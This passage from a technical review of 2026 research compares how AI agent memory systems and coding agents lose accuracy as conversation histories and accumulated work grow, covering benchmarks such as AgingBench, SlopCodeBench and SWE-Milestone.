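OpenClaw's plain text notes did about as well as HippoRAG's graph at 400 sessions with the largest model. The OpenClaw figures come from only 200 questions, so they could be off by about six points, and its small decline could be chance. Still, they don't support the idea that a more elaborate structure keeps a memory system accurate as history is added, and HippoRAG and LiCoMemory are both hierarchical but only one of them stayed accurate.

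A larger model also can't recover what a memory system failed to store. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) tested this on one LoCoMo conversation by varying which model built the memory and which answered from it. When GPT-4o mini built the memory for a system called Zep, GPT-4o mini answered 43% of the questions and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 45%. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 87% when it had built the memory itself.

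### Low scores with almost nothing stored

Some of the worst results in the table have little to do with added history. Before anyone added a session, Qwen3-235B could have read everything in memory at once, and with HippoRAG it answered 84.8% of questions. With Mem0 it managed 23.2%, and it made more than two memory calls in 46% of runs although there was hardly anything to search. The added sessions then cost it another 6.4 points. (Mem0 and the two MemOS systems had 500 questions each, not the 2,000 that HippoRAG had, but a different sample is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.)

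This could be a fault in how the team connected Mem0 to the agent, or a poor fit between Mem0 and an agent that decides for itself when to stop searching. Other tests suggest that Mem0 can do better. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using Mem0 answered 57.0% of questions correctly on LongMemEval histories of about 50 sessions, also marked by GPT-4o mini. In the added-history test, Qwen3-8B with Mem0 can't have been right more than 14.4% of the time at 400 sessions, whatever the budget, because the other 85.6% of runs had already ended in a wrong answer. Model size and history size both differ between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't prove a fault. But Qwen3-8B scored 58.2% at 400 sessions with HippoRAG, so neither the model nor the amount of history is enough to explain such a low score.

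MemOS also scored poorly in *Hippocampus* (2026), which tested it on histories of about 500 sessions and reports accuracies between 2.5% and 20.4%, depending on the kind of question. This makes a connection fault specific to Shao and colleagues' test less likely, though *Hippocampus* presents a competing system, so its authors had little reason to optimize MemOS's performance.

A memory system's advantage over plain search can depend on which embedding model the plain search uses, and this problem affects all six systems. Most memory searches use an embedding model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) reports that Mem0 scored 72.7% on 88 LongMemEval questions, while a plain search of the raw conversations scored 61.4%. Changing only the plain search's embedding model raised its score to 73.9%, which erased Mem0's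 advantage. Zhou and colleagues found a bigger effect when they made the same kind of change, with plain search rising from 63.2% to 78.0%. None of the six memory systems they tested beat the better version of plain search.

Shao and colleagues let each system keep its own way of splitting, indexing and ranking text. Their results therefore can't show how much of LiCoMemory's advantage over HippoRAG comes from its hierarchy and how much from a component that an engineer could swap into either system.

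### Much smaller drops on LoCoMo

The team repeated the test of HippoRAG and LiCoMemory on 282 LoCoMo questions and found far less decline:

| Model | HippoRAG, 0 to 400 added | LiCoMemory, 0 to 400 added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% to 56.0% | 7.1% to 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.3% to 58.5% | 58.5% to 57.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% to 63.5% | 69.5% to 66.3% |

The drops range from 0.7 to 3.2 points. Apart from LiCoMemory with Qwen3-8B, each score has a 95% interval of five to six points either way, so no single drop can be distinguished from chance. All six scores fell, which hints at a small real effect, but they come from the same questions, so they are not independent evidence. Comparing each question's result with and without the added sessions would be a more sensitive test. Others could do this because Shao and colleagues have published the record of each run.

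The reversal doesn't appear here either. At both sizes, LiCoMemory led with Qwen3-235B and HippoRAG led with the two smaller models. No combination reached 70% even with no history added, so the breakdown onset is 0 for all six and doesn't measure the effect of history.

The drops may be small because LoCoMo questions tend to ask about a named speaker. If the added sessions come from conversations between other people, a search that includes the name would skip most of them. Including a name wouldn't narrow the search much in a real user's history, because nearly every session is about the same person.

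### Repeat runs and marking

The agents answered each question once at each history size, at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely next word. The published intervals therefore reflect the choice of questions, not how much an agent's answers might vary between runs. In a test of a different model and memory system in *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026), repeating identical requests changed the mark on 1.5% to 2.3% of questions, and the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Variation on that scale couldn't produce HippoRAG's loss of 16 to 20 points, but it could account for LiCoMemory's changes of about a point, which are best read as no measurable change over this range.

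Nobody checked a sample of the grades GPT-4o mini gave by hand. If it makes the same mistakes at every history size, they largely cancel out when measuring drops in score, but they still affect a comparison with a fixed threshold of 70%.

The marking method can affect scores more on some benchmarks than on others. Yadav had GPT-5.5 mark the same answers twice, first against the reference answers alone and then with the whole conversation as well. The score rose from 92.6% to 95.0% on LongMemEval and from 78.3% to 90.9% on LoCoMo. Peng gives an example of a correct answer being marked wrong. A LoCoMo question asks about a painting that Caroline shared, but in the conversation Melanie shared it. Claude Opus 5.5 pointed this out and was marked wrong. HippoRAG with Qwen3-235B finished 1.2 points below the threshold, so even the smaller, 2.4-point shift on LongMemEval would have changed its result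 from "broke down at 300" to "no breakdown".

### Newer models and longer histories

All the main results come from Qwen3 models, which are well behind current ones. The closest test with a newer model is Yadav's evaluation of a memory system that Yadav developed. Qwen 3.8 27B answered the same 500 LongMemEval questions from histories of about 50 and about 500 sessions. The memory system prepared up to 24,000 tokens of evidence for each question, and the model answered from that evidence without searching further. Its score fell from 92.6% with the shorter histories to 85.4% with the longer ones, as it missed 50 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 14 it had previously missed.

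The loss was very uneven:

| Kind of question | Questions | Right with about 50 sessions | Right with about 500 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something said in one session | 126 | 122 | 123 |
| A stated preference | 30 | 26 | 21 |
| A fact that changed | 78 | 74 | 71 |
| Combining several sessions | 133 | 117 | 102 |
| Working out dates | 133 | 124 | 110 |

Added history did not reduce accuracy when the answer lay in a single session. The model already got 97% of those questions right at 50 sessions, so it can't have lost much before that point either. Most questions in the added-history protocol also appear to need only one session, yet HippoRAG lost up to 20 points on them. A longer history therefore doesn't make that loss unavoidable, and a newer model, a better search or more returned text might prevent much of it. LiCoMemory's accuracy may have stayed level partly because the questions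 were easy, and it could decline on a set with more questions about dates or several sessions.

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) reports scores on BEAM, a benchmark with conversations of up to 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 5, reading the conversation directly, scored 82.2% at 100,000 tokens, 73.6% at 500,000 and 54.8% at 1 million. A much smaller 27-billion-parameter model, using the developers' memory harness, scored 72.2% at 500,000 tokens, 73.7% at 1 million and 67.2% at 10 million. BEAM uses different questions at each length, so neither set of scores isolates the effect of added text the way the scale ladder does. But both models were tested on the same benchmark at 1 million tokens, and the smaller one scored 19 points higher with the harness. Without it, the smaller model scored 40.1%.

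Better models can also change which memory system is worth using. On Peng's LoCoMo conversation, Mem0 beat reading the full history with GPT-4o mini (78% to 74%), lost to it with GPT-6 Luna (80% to 92%) and tied with it at 95% with Claude Opus 5.5. That conversation has only 19 sessions, short enough for all three models to read in full. At 400 LongMemEval sessions, or about a million tokens, reading everything is expensive and not always possible, so the ranking could easily change again.

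## May to November 2026: testing memory over many sessions

The added-history test kept the user's facts fixed while unrelated conversations accumulated. In ordinary use, the facts also change, many memory systems keep rewriting what they have stored, and the owner eventually replaces the model. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AgingBench, to measure the effects of these changes. They study how an agent's reliability changes while its model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same. Reliability can change because the agent answers from its memory, which is different after every session.

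The team, at the University of Texas at Austin, released AgingBench in May 2026 and rebuilt much of it for a second version in November. The May version had seven scenarios and 14 models, and some of its runs used coding agents such as Claude Code. Most of its runs covered only 8 to 12 sessions. The November version has six scenarios, ten memory systems and six small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with histories of 50 to 200 sessions. The measures differ too, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. The project page for *Your Agents Are Aging Too* leads with an 85% fall in recall, which comes from the May version. The results below are from the November version unless stated otherwise.

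### Four mechanisms of decline

Compression aging happens when a memory system shortens what it stores and drops a detail that someone later needs. In an illustration on the project page, a specification names PostgreSQL 15 as a project's main database and forbids any other without one person's written approval. After several sessions of summarising, the memory records only that the project uses a relational database, and the agent agrees to set up MongoDB.

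Interference aging happens when the memory still holds the right fact but the agent confuses it with similar material. For example, a team might set a target of 85% for test coverage, the share of its code that its tests run. Five sessions later, a report lists actual coverage as 87%. When someone asks for the target, the agent answers 87%.

Revision aging happens when a fact changes and the agent uses an old version or draws a wrong conclusion from the changes. For example, one simulated user keeps moving between coworking spaces, and an agent with this problem names a space the user has already left.

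Maintenance aging happens when somebody changes the agent or its memory and the answers get worse. In the example on the project page, an operator deletes old transcripts, and an agent that could name a shop's best-selling product can then say only that several fitness products sold well. In the November version, the change is replacing the model that writes the memory.

The boundaries are not always clear. In another illustration, a user with a shellfish allergy learns that squid and octopus are unsafe too. The summary drops the addition, and the agent later approves an order of calamari. The project page classes this as revision aging, but it could just as well be compression aging, since the summary lost the detail. The November version reduces the overlap by giving each mechanism its own measure of loss:

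| Mechanism | Loss |
|---|---|
| Compression | Share of facts whose value is missing from memory at the last checkpoint |
| Interference | Accuracy at the first checkpoint minus accuracy at the last, counting only facts whose value is in memory at the time |
| Revision | Share of changing facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one at the last checkpoint |
| Maintenance | Of the facts in memory at the first checkpoint, the share that remain at the last checkpoint without the event, minus the share that remain with it |

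### How a timeline works

A program generates a timeline, which is a series of dated conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. Zhu and colleagues start from LongMemEval conversations, rewrite them to suit one of six settings (such as research, software or everyday life), and insert short exchanges that contain the test material. In one session, a user who wants help with a meal plan also mentions reserving a library study room and gives a membership number, 46912. Later sessions give the numbers of 12 other people, including an uncle and a cousin. Other sessions mention the library without giving a number.

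A graph links all this material. For each question, it records which exchanges contain the answer, which contain a competing value, and which later version replaces an earlier one. A program can therefore work out the correct answer at any point in the timeline. The correct answer to "What is my current coworking space?" is ZenCubicle at session 8, WhimsyHaven at session 100 and OrbitHaven at session 200. The same user's nutritionist never changes, so a question about them serves as a control. Some questions, such as where the company that developed the user's budgeting app has its headquarters, require several linked facts.

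The main experiment uses 50 sessions. The user states every ordinary fact in the first eight, and the agent answers the same eight questions about them at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. Plotting its accuracy against the number of sessions gives an aging curve. Because the facts and questions stay the same, a fall in the curve must come from the later sessions or from what the memory system did with its contents. Each combination of model and memory system ran on 18 timelines, or 144 facts, except for one older Claude model, which ran on 12 timelines.

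Each answer is a single name or number, and a program marks it without using a language model. The program ignores capitalization and punctuation and allows up to two extra words, such as a title or a unit. The team used two other models as checks. GPT-6 Sol flagged 3.7% of the questions as ambiguous or otherwise faulty, and GPT-4o found marking errors in about 0.3% of answers, far too few to produce the larger losses.

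To test the effect of maintenance, the researchers run the same timeline twice. The original model writes the memory throughout one run, while a different model takes over at session 30 in the other. The same model answers the questions in both. Comparing the runs separates the effect of the replacement from losses that would have happened anyway.

### Separating write, read and use errors

A wrong answer can arise at three stages. The memory system may have failed to store the fact properly, the search may have failed to find it, or the model may have had it and misused it. To tell these apart, the researchers put the same questions to the agent under three conditions:

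1. In the normal condition, P1, the agent uses its own memory and its own searches.
2. With perfect retrieval, P2, the agent receives every item in its own memory that contains the right answer or a competing one, whatever it searches for.
3. With perfect context, P3, it receives the original exchanges that state the right answer and the competing ones.

Neither P2 nor P3 tells the agent which value is right. If P1, P2 and P3 also stand for the accuracy under each condition, then

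read error = P2 − P1

write error = P3 − P2

use error = 1 − P3.

Moving from P1 to P2 changes only what the search returns, so the gain measures what better retrieval could recover. Moving from P2 to P3 replaces the stored items with the original text, so the gain measures what the memory lost or garbled in storage. The remaining errors, 1 − P3, occur even though the agent has all it needs. The two gains and the remaining errors add up to 1 − P1, the agent's total error rate, because P2 and P3 cancel.

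Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in normal use, 75 with perfect retrieval and 95 with perfect context. Its 40 failures then consist of 15 read errors, 20 write errors and 5 use errors. Without better storage, improving search could correct at most 15 of them.

The calculation works only if each step improves accuracy. Perfect retrieval also includes every competing value, which could confuse an agent that would otherwise have seen only the right one. If accuracy fell from 60 to 55, the read error would be −5, which cannot be a share of failures. Zhu and colleagues report a clear case of this as an anomaly.

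Three of the systems give the model the whole memory, so there is no search step and P2 doesn't apply. For these, the researchers measure write and read errors together as P3 − P1, then separate them by whether the right value appears anywhere in the memory.

### One wrong answer with two different repairs

In one timeline, a user has a budgeting app, PennyTrack, that works with ZephyrBank. Much later, the user mentions that Alex has an app, CoinWatch, that works with StarlingBank. At session 50, the researchers asked seven memory systems, all running on GPT-6 Luna, which banking service the user's app works with. Six answered StarlingBank instead of ZephyrBank.

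Naive RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), the simplest of these systems, stores every exchange word for word and searches by meaning. Its search returned mentions of both banks but not the exchange that says CoinWatch belongs to Alex. The top result read "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank", and the model took "it" to be the user's app. The model answered correctly with perfect retrieval and with two other systems, LightMem and MemoryOS.

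Perfect retrieval didn't help Mem0. Its stored notes record that the user has PennyTrack, and another note mentions ZephyrBank, but nothing connects the two. Its note about StarlingBank begins with "It", but the sentence that showed what "It" referred to is missing. Two systems that keep summaries had lost all mention of ZephyrBank. With these three systems, the model answered correctly only when given the original conversation.

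The example also shows why a diagnosis can't prove a cause. Naive RAG's mistake counts as a read error, but the right bank was among its search results, and the model answered after one search when it could have searched again. Better retrieval would have fixed the mistake, but a more careful model might have fixed it too.

The order of the conditions also limits the diagnosis. None of them combines perfect storage with the system's own search, so the results don't show that better storage alone would have prevented Mem0's failure. Naive RAG stores the conversation perfectly and still named the wrong bank. If Mem0 also stored everything, its search might still fail. Zhu and colleagues treat the diagnosis as identifying a candidate for repair, which is all the design can support.

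### Results for ten memory systems

Each cell below gives the loss with GPT-4o mini, then with GPT-6 Luna. In each case, the same model writes the memory and answers the questions. A loss of 0.37 means 37 percentage points, and lower is better.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.57 / 0.54 | no event |
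| HippoRAG 2 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Self-managed | 0.76 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.06 | −0.21 / 0.18 |
| Summarize | 0.88 / 0.56 | 0.15 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.13 | −0.03 / 0.24 |
| Consolidating | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.07 / −0.01 |
| A-Mem | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.22 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
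| LightMem | 0.22 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.23 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| SimpleMem | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.11 | 0.43 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.87 / 0.35 | −0.01 / 0.01 |

In the self-managed system, the model keeps notes and adds, rewrites or deletes them after each session. The summarizing system rewrites the whole memory every session. The consolidating system keeps the latest session word for word and summarizes older ones.

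No system had the lowest loss on all four measures with either model. Several, including HippoRAG 2 (a later version of the system that declined when Shao and colleagues added irrelevant history), kept every fact but failed to use many of them. Spending more didn't reliably help. With GPT-6 Luna, the 18 timelines cost at least $18.00 for A-Mem and $1.30 for Naive RAG, but the two systems lost almost the same amount to interference. With the newer model, SimpleMem came close to the best score on every measure, so a buyer might not have to choose which kind of failure to accept.

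A system can score well in the table after losing nearly everything. Consolidating with GPT-6 Luna kept about 4 of its 144 facts, and its interference loss of 0.17 depends on those few at the last checkpoint. Its revision loss of 0.04 is the lowest in the table, but the measure counts only answers that give another version of the fact. An agent that always said it didn't know where the user now works would therefore score a perfect 0.

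The maintenance results depend on which model takes over. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o mini, the notebook kept more facts than it would have without the change, so the loss is negative. The notebook kept fewer facts when GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-6 Luna, with a loss of roughly 0.06 to 0.30 based on the spread between timelines. Summarize's loss of 0.24 can't be distinguished from zero. Owners usually move to a newer model, and replacement in that direction did no measurable harm.

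### Curves that cross

A test at session 8 would often have picked the wrong system. These are the shares of fact questions that agents answered correctly at sessions 8 and 50:

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in view | 93% to 8% | 100% to 94% | 97% to 97% |
| Naive RAG | 95% to 58% | 99% to 62% | 98% to 69% |
| Self-managed | 48% to 19% | 90% to 87% | 97% to 92% |
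| Consolidating | 52% to 7% | 49% to 2% | 91% to 8% |

With GPT-6 Luna, Naive RAG led the notebook by nine points at session 8 but trailed it by 25 at session 50. With GPT-4o mini, it led throughout. Consolidating with Claude Haiku 5.5 looked good at session 8 but was almost useless by session 50.

Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, found a similar reversal in a simulation of six users over nine weeks of chat and email. At week 3, a curated memory, which a model keeps within a fixed size, scored 81.2% and a graph-based memory scored 75.9%. By week 9, the curated memory scored 78.4% and the graph 90.4%. On questions about the earliest material, the curated memory fell from 96% to 72% because the model had deleted old entries to make room. The sample is small, but the change between weeks 3 and 9 favoured the graph for five of the six users when one model marked the answers and for all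 six when another did.

A memory that the model writes for itself comes out ahead in AgingBench but behind in Spencer's test. Size limits may explain the difference, since the instructions for AgingBench's notebook don't limit its length.

### What a stronger model repairs

Zhu and colleagues find that a stronger model improves the stages it performs itself but has little effect on the others. In the self-managed system, where the model decides what to write down, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna cut the compression loss from 0.76 to 0.09. A program calculates that loss by searching the memory for each value, so the improvement doesn't depend on the newer model being a better reader. In Naive RAG, no language model writes the memory, and a separate embedding model ranks the search results. Its interference loss was 0.37 with either GPT model.

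SimpleMem fits the same pattern. It uses the language model to plan searches and review the results, and its interference loss fell from 0.29 to 0.11. Mem0 uses the model to decide whether a new statement should replace an old one, and its revision loss fell from 0.87 to 0.35.

A stronger language model didn't reduce the loss from consolidating, even though the model writes the summaries. The compression loss was 0.88 with the weaker model and 0.97 with the stronger one, probably because the model has to follow fixed rules. The instructions require it to preserve every name, number and date, but for long histories they limit the summary to 2% of the length of the text it replaces. If the summary is still too long after a second attempt, the software cuts off the end.

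One fact in the Summarize system, which works under the same instructions, shows the effect. In session 4, a user mentions being loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. GPT-6 Luna kept a line about this in its summary through session 30, but as the summary grew, the line moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. Every rewrite between sessions 31 and 35 was over the limit, and each time the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end. The brand was gone by session 35. A better writer might have put the line earlier in the summary, but it couldn't have fit everything within the limit.

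GPT-4o mini lost the same fact from its notebook in a different way. It recorded VelvetEssence as a "store", so when asked about cosmetics, it picked a neighbour's brand from another note. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. Until then, the value was still in memory, so the compression measure would have counted the fact as retained even though the agent was already answering wrongly.

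Repeated rewriting carries small errors from one version of a memory into the next, and there is independent evidence that it does harm even with a more capable model. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a stream of abstract puzzles, with a memory of lessons from earlier ones. Accuracy was 43.2% when each update could rewrite existing lessons, 64.0% when updates could only add and delete lessons, and 76.6% when the agent kept its raw records.

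### Facts that change many times

Some answers are not stated in the history and have to be worked out from it, such as how many times the user has changed coworking space. Zhu and colleagues tested questions of this kind with GPT-6 Luna on 200-session timelines, with 6 to 30 versions of each changing fact.

| Versions | Naive RAG, current version | Naive RAG, previous version | Whole history, current version | Whole history, number of versions |
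|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 82% | 97% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 21% | 94% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 8% | 83% | 6% |

Naive RAG's accuracy drops sharply between 10 and 20 versions. The reason may be that each search returns only ten exchanges, as one did in the published example. If a search returned ten versions at random, the latest would be among them 50% of the time with 20 versions and 33% with 30. To identify the previous version, the model needs the latest two, which would both appear 24% of the time with 20 versions and 10% with 30. All four predictions are within three points of the results. The match could be partly luck, but it suggests that the search does little to favor newer versions and that the agent's further searches seldom make up for this.

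A model that reads the whole history avoids this problem and nearly always finds the current version, but it can't reliably count the changes. More memory wouldn't help, because the model already has all the information it needs. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such values as structured data that software updates with each change. If a database keeps a running total, for instance, the model doesn't have to recalculate it from 30 old conversations.

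### Requests and direct questions

Many items in AgingBench come in two forms, a direct question and a request that depends on the same fact. For example, the direct question is "Who is my current nutritionist?" and the request is to draft an email to the nutritionist about adding more allergen-free snacks to a meal plan. Both forms use the same history and have the same correct name, and the draft passes only if it contains that name.

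Requests expose more failures than direct questions, which tell the agent what to look for. With a request, the agent has to notice that it needs a stored fact, and it can write a polished email without one by using a placeholder such as "[name]". Searching for the request's own words can also miss the fact, since "snacks" and "meal plan" match many conversations that never mention the nutritionist. The May version gives some support for this explanation, because its coding agents looked things up more often before correct answers than before wrong ones.

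The researchers kept a request only if a model could complete it correctly when given all the relevant exchanges, so impossible requests don't explain the gap. Stricter marking may explain part of it, though. A direct question about how many vendors took part in a festival needs only a number, while the answer to the request has to name every vendor.

People mostly ask assistants to do things, so a test made up of direct questions probably overstates how well an assistant's memory works in practice. Task success can also overstate how well memory works. *MemAudit* (2026) reports that some agents completed the task and satisfied a simulated user, but left no record from which anyone could recover what they had learned about that user.

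### Differences from months of real use

AgingBench uses sessions as a stand-in for time. The conversations carry dates, but the agent works through them one after another. Its databases and tools stay the same, and the only change around it is the replacement of a model. Fifty sessions could take one user a week and another a year, so the curves can't be converted into months.

The generated histories are also unusually dense. The 50-session timelines contain as much competing material as the 200-session ones, and a single fact, such as the user's coworking space, changes 24 times. A budget or stock level might change that often, but few people switch coworking spaces that much. Most users would probably see these losses later than session 50, and some might never see them. The timelines also reuse some background conversations, so the 18 results for each system are not fully independent.

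All six models are small. GPT-6 Luna is the stronger of the two models in the main comparison, but Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, places it in OpenAI's lower tier, beneath Sol and the flagship Astra. To check its questions, the AgingBench team gave GPT-6 Sol the whole 50-session history, and Sol answered 99% of the questions correctly. An owner who can afford to have a mid-priced model read a history of that length may not need a memory system. For longer histories, larger models would probably write better notes, but a fixed search or a strict word limit could still reduce their accuracy.

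The instructions discourage the agent from admitting that it doesn't know, because they call for only a name or a number, with no explanation, and don't list "unknown" as a choice. Some agents declined to answer anyway, but others may have guessed when they would normally have said they weren't sure, which would raise the revision loss. Spencer's results suggest that this could affect some memory systems more than others. The most accurate system in Spencer's test gave a specific wrong answer in 94% of its errors, compared with 63% for a simple search-based memory. The problem doesn't affect compression and maintenance losses, because the program calculates them from the stored text.

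## March to December 2026: accumulated work and agents in service

In AgingBench, past sessions could affect an answer only through the agent's memory. A coding agent also starts each new task from the code it wrote before. Clumsy early code can make later features harder to add, even for an agent with a perfect memory. Two benchmarks released in March 2026 test for this, and several later studies look at agents that carry a whole session from one task into the next. In October, researchers published five months of scores for an agent in daily use, whose software, users and reviewers all changed during that time.

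### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems whose requirements grow from one checkpoint to the next, with 196 checkpoints in all. One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to handle only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third a search by code structure, the fourth automatic fixes, and the fifth Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints.

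At each checkpoint the agent receives the new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's inputs and expected outputs, so the agent decides how to organize the code. It never sees the tests. The researchers don't replace its code with a clean solution between checkpoints, so that the agent has to build on its own design.

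They track two kinds of decline in the code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions (a function is a named block of code that does one job). Each function has a mass,

mass = CC × √L,

where L is its number of lines and CC is its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through it, which goes up with every branch or loop. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

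Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 36 lines, and four with a CC of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72 and the small ones have 3 × √16 = 12 each, so erosion is 72 / 120, or 60%. If the agent adds a new feature to the large function, which grows to a CC of 20 and 64 lines, erosion rises to 77%. If it writes two new functions with a CC of 4 and 16 lines each instead, erosion falls to 47%.

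Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models and calculated the same measures for 473 Python projects on GitHub:

| | Agents | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
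| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because it handled each of seven options with a separate copy of nearly the same code.

The rates per step are hard to compare. An agent's step is a new set of features, while a step in a GitHub project is the gap between two randomly chosen changes, which might be a week of work or a corrected typo. The averages give a clearer comparison, since only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program, although most of the 473 are older and larger than anything the agents built.

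No model solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is strict because later checkpoints repeat earlier tests, so one uncorrected mistake can cause every later checkpoint to fail. But the average pass rate on the core tests, which cover only what the current specification states explicitly, still fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last.

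The worsening code may not explain the falling pass rate, because later checkpoints may simply be harder, and nobody tried them from a clean starting point. One of the study's experiments also counts against that explanation. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the number of checkpoints it fully passed also fell, from 29 to 18. With two other GPT models, the instruction made the code cleaner without raising the number of full passes. Cleaner code might improve pass rates over more than eight checkpoints, and it would help people who have to read the code sooner than that. For now, though, erosion is better treated as a separate problem than as an early warning of failed tests. The instruction also didn't stop the code from getting worse. Except with GPT-5.4, the code started cleaner and then declined at roughly the same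 pace as without the instruction.

### The same milestones with and without earlier mistakes

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released as EvoClaw, compares how coding agents perform when they build on their own earlier work and when they don't. It divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes that adds up to a working feature. In the continuous condition, an agent works through a project's milestones in one copy of the code, where its mistakes remain until it fixes them. In the independent condition, it starts each milestone from the code that the project's real developers had at that point.

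The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of tests for the new feature that the agent made pass. Precision compares those tests with the ones it broke:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1).

The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

Leading models scored over 80% in the independent condition, but the best result in the continuous condition was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Both conditions use the same milestones, so harder tasks can't explain the gap.

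However, the score exaggerates its size. An average milestone has about 17 tests for the new feature and 6,218 for features that already worked. An agent that passed all 17 but broke 100 of the others, or 1.6%, would have a precision of 15% and a score of 26%. Damage that the agent doesn't repair can also count against it again at later milestones. Deng and colleagues followed individual tests through each project and found that a growing share of later failures were inherited from earlier milestones or came from tests that could no longer run. So a score of 38% doesn't mean that the agent did 38% of the work, and much of the decline may come from a few early mistakes. Results are also low on a stricter measure, though, with no model fully completing more than 13.4% of milestones.

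Claude Opus 4.6 must have become worse at building new features in continuous work, though less dramatically than at keeping old ones from breaking. Its recall was about 56%, whereas a score above 80% requires a recall of at least 67% even if the agent breaks nothing. Deng and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that agents keep their ability to build new features but can't stop old ones from breaking.

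Continuous work also differs in that the agent keeps its earlier conversation, which the harness summarizes whenever it gets too long. The drop from 80% to 38% could therefore come from flawed code, the long conversation or both.

### Sessions that are not reset

Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes an experiment on the second of these. Romain Froger and colleagues, in *No Reset*, turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, memory, files and earlier actions all carry over. Agents were less reliable on these sequences than when each task started afresh. Training agents by reinforcement learning on whole sequences instead of single tasks improved their reliability, including on kinds of task not used in training. Voss gives no figures for the loss or the improvement, so it isn't clear from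 that account how much of the loss the training recovered.

*Think or Remember* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on sequences of four different tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The model solved 30 of 96 new tasks when each task started in a fresh session, and 17 when it carried its history along. In a second version, which removed the model's earlier reasoning from the history, it solved 26 with fresh sessions and 13 with the history. Carrying the history cost 60% as much as fresh sessions in the first version and 43% as much in the second, so an owner choosing on cost alone would have picked the less reliable option.

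Starting afresh isn't always better, because some tasks depend on what the agent learned earlier. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with no earlier experience completed 3% to 10% of the final tasks, and agents with relevant, up-to-date experience completed 97% to 100%. When a software change had made their experience out of date, more practice lowered the agents' success rate, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. These agents remembered the content correctly, such as whom to invite to a meeting, but entered it in the old way.

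Resetting these agents would have thrown away the content along with the outdated habit. Keeping notes instead of the full conversation reduced the loss from outdated experience from 53 percentage points to 20–30. Agents with notes were also much more likely to search the documentation (24–34%, against 2%).

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, reports that a reset partway through helps agents that are doing badly and hurts those that are doing well. Some of that pattern would appear even if resets did nothing, because the study sorts tasks by the agent's accuracy without a reset and then compares those same results with a second run that includes one. Low scores would tend to rise and high ones to fall by chance alone.

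Keeping earlier work can also help agents. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) had agents carry out a series of research tasks. Those that kept their earlier work had the biggest advantage when time was short, and agents that started afresh partly caught up when given longer. The main danger was that an agent would apply an earlier lesson to a task where it didn't hold. Together, these results suggest that how much an agent loses by not resetting depends on how much of the old material the new task needs and how much of it is still true.

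### A job-interview agent over five months

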